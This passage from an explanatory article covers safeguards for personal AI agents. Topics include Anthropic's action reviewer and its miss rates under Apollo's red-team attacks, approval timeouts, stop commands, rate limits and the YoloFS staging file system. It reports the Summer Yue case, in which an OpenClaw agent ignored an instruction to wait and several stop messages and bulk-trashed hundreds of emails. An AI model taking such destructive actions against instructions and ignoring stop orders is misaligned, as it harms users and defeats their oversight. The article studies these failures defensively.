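Anthropic's reviewer makes that judgement from the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that its justifications can't sway the verdict, and removes the contents of web pages and files because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. OpenClaw says its reviewer gets the command and technical details about where it will run. When Anthropic showed its reviewer only the actions, the reviewer missed fewer dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

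A reviewer like Anthropic's might well have stopped the agent from deleting the landlord's email, since "tidy my inbox" doesn't clearly authorise 300 deletions. It would probably not have caught the missing bag, because the user did ask for a new flight and the reviewer never sees the airline's page offering luggage. Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's documentation, so Claude is less likely to ask about the bag.

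When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. It may find one or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns control to the user and goes back to manual approval. OpenClaw also brings in a person after three denials in a row, and its reviewer can send a single doubtful command straight to the user.

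### How many harmful actions get through

Anthropic tested an early version of the reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and found that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Instinct seems to have made a similar mistake when it sent Bhatia's unfinished email.

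Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later attacked the reviewer with synthetic examples of dangerous behaviour. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic. Apollo had shown Anthropic some of those attacks, but the reviewer also improved on a set that Apollo had withheld, catching about half of the attacks it had previously missed. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't an estimate of how often the reviewer fails in ordinary use.

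In the comparison of flagged sessions from real use mentioned earlier, serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of sessions with auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. The difference held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

The comparison is limited because Anthropic examined only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from users who had agreed to let it use their data, and didn't report how often its systems flag each kind of session. Suppose they flag one in 1,000 manual sessions but three in 1,000 auto sessions, perhaps because people leave the agent to do longer and riskier jobs in auto mode. Flagged sessions with serious harm would then make up 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto sessions, so manual approval would look slightly safer. If the systems flagged manual sessions more often instead, auto mode would look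 even better. The controlled experiment, in which the reviewer blocked 89% of the planted commands, is stronger evidence that the reviewer catches more than people do.

### Why most alarms are false

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate reviewer can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a month, of which 20 are harmful. A reviewer that catches 89% of them flags about 18. If it also flags 2% of the 9,980 harmless actions, that adds about 200 false alarms:

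17.8 + 199.6 ≈ 217 alerts

Only about 8% of the alerts are real. The 2% is an assumption. The table compares it with the two rates Anthropic measured for its early reviewer, keeping the other figures the same.

| Share of harmless actions flagged | Alerts per month | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% (quick verdict alone) | 866 | 2% |
| 2% (assumed) | 217 | 8% |
| 0.4% (after the second look) | 58 | 31% |

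Hospitals have a similar problem. Bedside monitors sound so many alarms that need no action that staff can respond more slowly or turn down the volume. Researchers call this alarm fatigue. It differs from ordinary habituation because staff have also learned, correctly, that most alarms are false.

A user who took alerts seriously only as often as they proved real would stop one or two of the 18 harmful actions with 217 alerts a month, and five or six with 58. When the user has the final say, reducing false alarms can therefore prevent more harm than flagging a few more dangerous actions.

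Auto mode avoids much of this by sending most blocks back to the agent. After a false alarm, the agent usually needs only one more attempt, and the user never sees the alarm. Similarly, a personal agent that is blocked from deleting emails could archive them instead. It has fewer alternatives when the reviewer blocks a payment, because paying a different person isn't a safer way to do the same thing.

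### When nobody answers

Suppose the agent asks about the £64 flight change while the user's phone is in a bag. The agent can refuse the change, wait, go ahead, or try to reach the user some other way.

By default, OpenClaw refuses to run a command if the approval request expires or no approval screen is available. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals — advanced*, in many cases it also tells the agent that the command didn't run, so the agent has less reason to report success. Claude Code also denies an action if its reviewer returns no verdict. Refusing is the safest choice when a delay does no harm, but if the agent is booking a flight, the user may lose the last seat.

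LookOut gave users time to answer before withdrawing with an apologetic gesture, and it waited longer when it was more confident that they wanted help. A chat agent could instead base the deadline on when the offer expires. It should also recheck the facts before acting on a late reply, since a "yes" sent at 9 p.m. to a question from 3 p.m. may approve a fare that no longer exists.

Going ahead means treating silence as consent. OpenClaw lets its owner choose this, and one of its ready-made settings turns it on. The payment example shows when it might make sense. With a 1% chance of losing £200, a payment worth £10 has an average value of £7.90, so making it is better than doing nothing. If the possible loss is £2,000, the average is −£10.10. But permission doesn't depend only on averages. A user who told the agent to check before sending any email hasn't changed that rule by failing to look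 at their phone. Going ahead without a reply is easier to justify when the agent is choosing an aisle seat than when it is sending a message.

Contacting the user on another channel takes more of their attention, so it suits urgent, high-stakes decisions. OpenClaw can send the same approval request to several chat apps. For certain sensitive commands in a Discord group, it can send the request privately to the owner on Telegram. Instinct's phone call five minutes before a signing deadline is more forceful. If several devices show the same request, the software should accept only the first answer and show it on the other devices, as OpenClaw's phone apps do.

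Often the agent can do part of the task while it waits for the user's reply. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when a program is unsure what the user wants. For example, the agent could move the 300 emails to a folder without deleting any, and could reserve the Friday seat if the airline offers a free hold.

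## Stopping an agent from a phone and undoing what it did

If an agent moves 300 emails to a folder, the user can move them back whenever they notice. If it is deleting them, the user first has to stop it, and from a phone that usually means sending a message in the same chat thread they use for everything else. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, sent several such messages, but the agent kept going.

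### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and gave it instructions over WhatsApp. For some weeks it had worked well on a small inbox of unimportant email, which Yue called a "toy" inbox. Yue then asked it to check the real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to posts that Willison (2026) reproduced.

The real inbox was much bigger. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job can fill it. The agent then makes room by replacing the earlier part of the conversation with a shorter summary, a process called compaction. Yue says the instruction to wait was lost during this process.

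The screenshot Yue posted shows the agent's commands arriving in the chat. A comment in one command describes a "nuclear option", which was to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" apart from the emails on a list to keep. Yue asked what was going on at 6:00 p.m., then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. None of these messages stopped the agent. Yue ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb" and ended the deletions by killing all the processes on it, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had close to 10 million views by early March.

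Three of the four steps needed to avert a harm went well here: the commands appeared in the thread, Yue saw them while the agent was still working, and Yue recognised the problem within a minute or so. The fourth step, stopping the agent, failed. Many users wouldn't have seen the commands at all, because OpenClaw normally shows them in a chat only if the user has turned on more detailed messages.

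Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) puts the loss at more than 200 emails, and an AI-written OECD summary, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, puts it at "hundreds". The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1542* (2026), records only an attempt to delete emails.

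The best evidence of what happened to the emails is a message the agent later sent Yue, which Landymore quotes in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. In it, the agent admitted that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". This is the agent's own account, but it fits the commands in the screenshot, which excluded recent emails and those on the list. Archived emails are easy to find again, and trashed emails can usually be recovered for a while, so Yue may have permanently lost little. None of these accounts gives the number of emails Yue recovered.

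### An instruction is not a limit

We can't be sure that compaction was the cause. Yue had earlier deleted instructions to be proactive from the agent's files, and wondered afterwards whether one had survived. When Yue asked the agent if it remembered the instruction to wait, it answered that it did and had violated it. That would mean the instruction was still in its context, but the answer is poor evidence of what the context contained an hour earlier, because Yue's question had just told the agent that such an instruction existed.

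Both failures are fairly common. In the file-damage reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, the agent ignored an explicit instruction in 38 cases, and compaction had removed the instruction in 28. Some cases involved both. A better model would presumably ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that compaction had removed.

One remedy is to put the instruction in a memory file, which survives compaction, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains. Yue's agent did this after the incident, saving a permanent rule to show its plan and get approval before acting. This helps the agent remember the instruction but doesn't ensure that it obeys. In one of the reports, an agent explained that it gets absorbed in a problem and will "skip the step of checking the rules".

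Neither problem would have mattered if the agent had only had permission to read the inbox. Even if it had lost or ignored the instruction, the mail service would have blocked every deletion. Read-only access would also have been enough for the job, since Yue wanted suggestions.

The weeks of success were evidence only of how the agent handles small inboxes, which may never fill the context window. A user who wants to know how an agent will handle 20,000 emails has to try it on about that many, preferably without giving it permission to delete any.

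### Why the stop messages had no effect

A gateway can handle a "stop" message in two ways. It can recognise the message as a command and cancel the run without involving the model, or it can pass the message on as ordinary conversation. In the second case, the message waits until the model is ready for more input, and what happens next depends on the model's response.

In early 2026, ordinary messages to OpenClaw could wait a long time before reaching the model. The default setting was "collect", according to a copy of OpenClaw's older documentation kept by openskynet. With this setting, OpenClaw held everything the user sent until the agent had finished its current turn, according to a user's notes, OpenClaw Optimization's *streaming and queue mode*. It isn't clear which setting Yue used, but under the default, an order to stop deleting would have reached the model only after the deleting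 was over.

OpenClaw already had a stop word. Tom's Hardware reported that readers told Yue a plain "stop" would have worked. Yue had typed three longer phrases, as most people would when a polite first attempt fails.

The software changed within days. In the notes for version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) listed new phrases that cancel a run, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and said that stop phrases now work with exclamation marks. The notes don't mention Yue, but judging by the phrases, Yue's messages almost certainly prompted the change. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, also includes "stop don't do anything", so all three of Yue's messages would now work.

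A stop phrase still has to be the whole message. OpenClaw would handle "Stop deleting my emails" as conversation because it isn't on the list of stop phrases, even though it is the most natural thing to type. It is safest to send only "stop" and explain later.

### Messages sent during a run

The default has changed as well. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes four settings for messages that arrive while the agent is working:

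| Setting | What OpenClaw does with the message |
|---|---|
| Steer (the default) | Passes it to the agent at the next break in the work |
| Followup | Keeps it until the run ends, then starts a new run |
| Collect | Keeps it until the run ends, then combines it with other waiting messages where possible |
| Interrupt | Cancels the run and starts on the new message |

"Steer" is much better than "collect", but how soon the next break comes depends on how the agent has arranged its work. Suppose the agent has requested 20 deletions and the user's message arrives during the third. If the deletions run one after another, OpenClaw lets the third finish, skips the other 17 and tells the model that they didn't run. If the agent launched all 20 together, they all run, according to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*.

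A single command can also loop through the entire inbox, and the message then waits until the loop finishes. One comment in Yue's screenshot was about looping until everything old was gone, so "steer" might not have saved many emails either.

Even after the break, the model has only received a request to stop. OpenClaw warns that asking the agent in ordinary language to stop doesn't confirm that it has stopped, whereas a proper stop command reports what happened. A message that appears in the thread, even with two ticks in WhatsApp, hasn't necessarily reached the agent. OpenClaw's web interface has a "Send now" link that can interrupt some tools mid-action, but that doesn't help someone using WhatsApp.

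"Interrupt" suits people who expect to stop their agent by messaging it in their own words, but any message, including "how's it going?", cancels the run.

Other agents have similar delays. Claude Code also holds most commands sent during a response until the turn ends, according to Anthropic's documentation. Unique AG's *Task Cancellation* describes a toolkit in which a stop button only sets a marker in a database. The agent's program stops when it next checks for the marker, so the agent may keep working after the button has responded to a tap.

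### What keeps running after a stop

The user can stop OpenClaw by sending "/stop" or one of the listed phrases. OpenClaw first clears any waiting messages, so that none of them can start a new run as the current one ends. It then stops the current run and any helper agents that run had started, and its reply gives the number of helpers stopped.

Stopping the agent doesn't necessarily end programs it left running in the background. Under OpenClaw's instructions, the user ends one of these by asking the agent to kill it and giving the program's ID. A user whose agent has just ignored three orders may be reluctant to rely on it for this.

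The same command can do different things in different products. In the agent covered by Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*, "/stop" kills all background programs. OpenClaw's version leaves the gateway running, as All Things How points out, so stopping today's parking payment wouldn't cancel tomorrow's. OpenClaw also ignores stop commands from anyone not on the owner's list of approved senders, which could surprise a user who borrows a partner's phone in an emergency.

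Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause harm. If the agent is stopped after cancelling Thursday's flight but before booking Friday's, the user could be left with neither. The agent should make the new booking first if the airline allows it. The reply to a stop command should list what the agent has already done, taken from action records. A reply such as "Stopped. Thursday's flight is cancelled and Friday's is not booked" would show the user what to fix.

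A user can easily test in advance whether the agent will stop by giving it a long, harmless job, such as listing every newsletter from the past five years, and sending "stop" partway through. People who use hosted agents such as Muse and Instinct have more reason to try this, because those agents run on the companies' computers, which users can't shut down themselves.

### How much damage happens before the stop

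For harm that builds up at a steady rate,

damage = rate × (time to notice + time to react + time for the stop to take effect)

Suppose an agent deletes five emails a second. The user takes 40 seconds to notice, 10 seconds to type "stop", and the run ends 30 seconds after that. The damage is

5 × (40 + 10 + 30) = 400 emails

A stop that worked instantly would save 150 of them. So would noticing after 10 seconds instead of 40.

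The table compares this user with one who doesn't look at the phone for two hours, and assumes an inbox large enough that the agent never runs out of emails.

| Safeguard | Emails deleted if the user notices in 40 seconds | Emails deleted if the user notices in 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 36,200 |
| The stop works instantly | 250 | 36,050 |
| At most 10 deletions a minute | 13 | 1,207 |
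| At most 50 deletions without approval | 50 | 50 |
| Read-only access | 0 | 0 |

A perfect stop command makes almost no difference when the user is away, because the wait before they notice a problem is by far the longest of the three times. Chat makes that wait longer, as the delays between check-ins showed. Limits that don't depend on the user work much better. A limit on the total keeps the damage from growing for as long as nobody looks, which a limit on speed doesn't do.

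The formula treats every email as equally important and assumes the agent works at a constant pace. Like the formulas for check-ins, it doesn't apply to harm done by a single action, such as sending a salary list to the wrong client.

### Limits that work while nobody is looking

Narrow access is the strongest protection because it rules out some actions entirely instead of limiting their number. An agent that sorts newsletters might be able to move emails but not delete them, and one that books restaurants doesn't need access to the inbox at all. The drawback is that the agent can do less. Users connect an agent to everything because they can't predict which account the next request will need, and each missing permission interrupts them at an awkward time.

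Limiting an agent's speed causes little inconvenience. At ten deletions a minute, clearing 300 emails takes half an hour instead of one minute. That would frustrate someone waiting at a computer, but a user who has put the phone away won't notice. A limit of 50 deletions without approval is more of a nuisance, since the user would have to approve the other 250, possibly in several batches.

Spending caps, like the one suggested for the parking agent, also limit the total. They miss commitments that cost nothing at first, such as a free trial that turns into a subscription or a hotel room with a cancellation fee.

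Delayed sending gives the user a period in which a stop can still prevent the harm. If each email waits for a time D before it leaves, and the user needs a time T to notice the problem and stop the agent, then

emails that leave = rate × (T − D)

or none if D is longer than T. Suppose an agent sends one mistaken reminder a minute and the user needs 20 minutes to catch it. Without a delay, 20 reminders go out. A 15-minute delay reduces that to five, and a 30-minute delay to zero. A delay of ten seconds, which is enough for a person who has just spotted their own typing error, would do almost nothing here.

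The stop command also has to stop any emails that are waiting to be sent. If the agent has already handed them to a mail program, cancelling the agent's run may leave them in the outbox, where they could still be sent. Some emails can't wait half an hour, so a service would need exceptions, preferably for people the user writes to often.

### Trash instead of deletion

For the landlord's email, the simplest safeguard is to let the agent move emails to the trash but not delete them permanently. Gmail keeps them there for 30 days. If the account is part of an organisation's paid Google Workspace plan, an administrator can restore them for another 25 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. After that, Google can't restore them either.

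Thirty days is enough time to recover a deleted email if the user notices that evening that it is gone. It may be too short for a lease renewal that the user doesn't think about until the landlord writes again six weeks later. Archiving also clears the email from the inbox but has no such deadline, so it is nearly always the better choice for tidying.

A large clear-out is also hard to undo, because the 300 emails are now in the trash with others that the user deleted on purpose. Restoring the whole trash would bring those back too. If the software labels each email, for example "removed by agent, 5 December", before moving it, the user can find and restore only that batch. The agent shouldn't be able to empty the trash or remove the label.

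### A file system that holds changes for review

Files on a computer often have no such protection, because a command that deletes or overwrites a file may take effect at once, bypassing the trash. Of the file damage reports whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could determine, 40% involved some permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. These reports probably overrepresent serious damage, since few people report a mistake they fixed quickly.

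In April 2026 Zhong and colleagues proposed a remedy, which they call YoloFS. It is a file system, the part of an operating system that stores files and finds them again, and it sits between the agent and the user's real files. It combines three methods:

- Staging keeps the agent's changes separate. The agent works as if it had deleted or edited a file, but the original stays untouched until the user accepts the changes. The agent can't accept them itself.
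- Snapshots record the state of the files after each command and show the agent exactly what changed. If a command did something unexpected, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot and try another way.
- Permissions apply to places, not commands. If a program tries to read a folder that the user hasn't made a decision about, YoloFS pauses it and asks. It refuses if nobody answers.

The last of these is necessary because once an agent has read a password, nobody can undo it. It also catches actions that systems miss when they judge commands by their wording. An agent can delete a file in dozens of ways, and a list of banned commands will omit some of them, but all of them go through the file system.

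The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small programming projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a tool meant to tidy the code's layout also deleted two documents. They used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and did not hint that it should look for trouble.

Without YoloFS, ten of the 11 tasks damaged real files. In the other, the agent analyzed the program, saw what it would do and asked the user. With YoloFS, none of the tasks damaged real files. In eight, the agent noticed the problem in the list of changes and undid it. In the other three, it accepted the harmful changes as normal, leaving the user to reject them. In one of those three, a command copied a project's code to a new folder for release and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but thought it was part of the procedure.

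This is strong evidence that agents can catch some of their own mistakes when they see the effects of a command instead of just its name. The evidence about users is weaker because a program played the user, so we don't know how many people would have spotted the three remaining problems on a phone. If they did as well as the people who caught 13 of 24 wrong answers in the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, they would catch one or two of the three. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes an odd change easy to see, whereas a real job might change hundreds of files.

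YoloFS doesn't seem to interfere much with routine work. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with it and 98% without it, and averaged 0.4 requests to the user per task with it and 0.9 without it. A chat user would get fewer interruptions and one review at the end.

YoloFS wouldn't have saved Yue's emails. It runs on Linux, not on a Mac, and the emails were on Google's servers, which a file system on the user's computer can't control. But the idea of holding changes until someone accepts them also works elsewhere. For example, an agent can leave an email as a draft or a purchase in the shopping basket. Calendar apps could hold an agent's changes in the same way, but a meeting is of little use to other people if they can't see it until the evening.

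### What nobody can take back

None of these safeguards can take back information that other people already have, such as an email they have read, a password an attacker has obtained, or a photo strangers have copied from a public page. The owner can change the password, but that doesn't reverse what the attacker has already done with it.

Other actions are reversible only if somebody else agrees, so an "undo" button for them can only send a request to a company or a stranger. A shop may take back a pair of shoes. Someone who receives a bank transfer by mistake may not return it, and a scammer won't. An airline may refund a cancelled ticket but has no duty to keep the seat, and a replacement could cost twice as much.

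An agent also can't recover lost time. If it declines a job interview by mistake and the user finds out after someone else has been hired, restoring the calendar entry doesn't help.

If an action can't be undone, the agent should either ask the user to confirm it, with enough detail to judge the request, or not be allowed to take it at all. For filing, sorting and drafting, a good undo is better than asking first, because the user only has to act when something goes wrong.

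### Taking access away

A user who no longer trusts an agent may text it, "Don't touch my email any more." This has the same weakness as Yue's instruction to wait, since it is only a sentence in a conversation. Deleting the thread or switching off the phone doesn't revoke the agent's access either, and OpenClaw can continue a run it has accepted after the app that started it disconnects.

Changing the agent's settings is better, but may not affect work in progress. OpenClaw fixes a run's configured permissions when the run begins and keeps them until it ends. It rechecks some things before each later action, including whether the owner has withdrawn the rights of the device or person that made the request. Few users will know which kind of permission they have changed, so it is safer to stop the run first, then change the settings, then look for scheduled jobs that would start another run.

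The most reliable way to withdraw access is through the account itself, because the mail service or bank can block the agent's requests whatever the agent's software does. If the user connected the agent through the mail service's own permission screen, removing that connection should be enough. If the agent has the password, or is still logged in through a browser, the user also has to change the password and sign out the other devices. The user needs to freeze or replace a saved card, though freezing it doesn't cancel what the user already owes.

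Copies of inbox data are harder to remove. The agent may have saved details from emails in its notes, which the user has to delete separately. The company behind a hosted agent may also have its own records, and the user has to rely on the company to delete those. To check that the agent can no longer read the inbox, the user can ask it for the subject of the latest email. If it answers correctly, it still has access.
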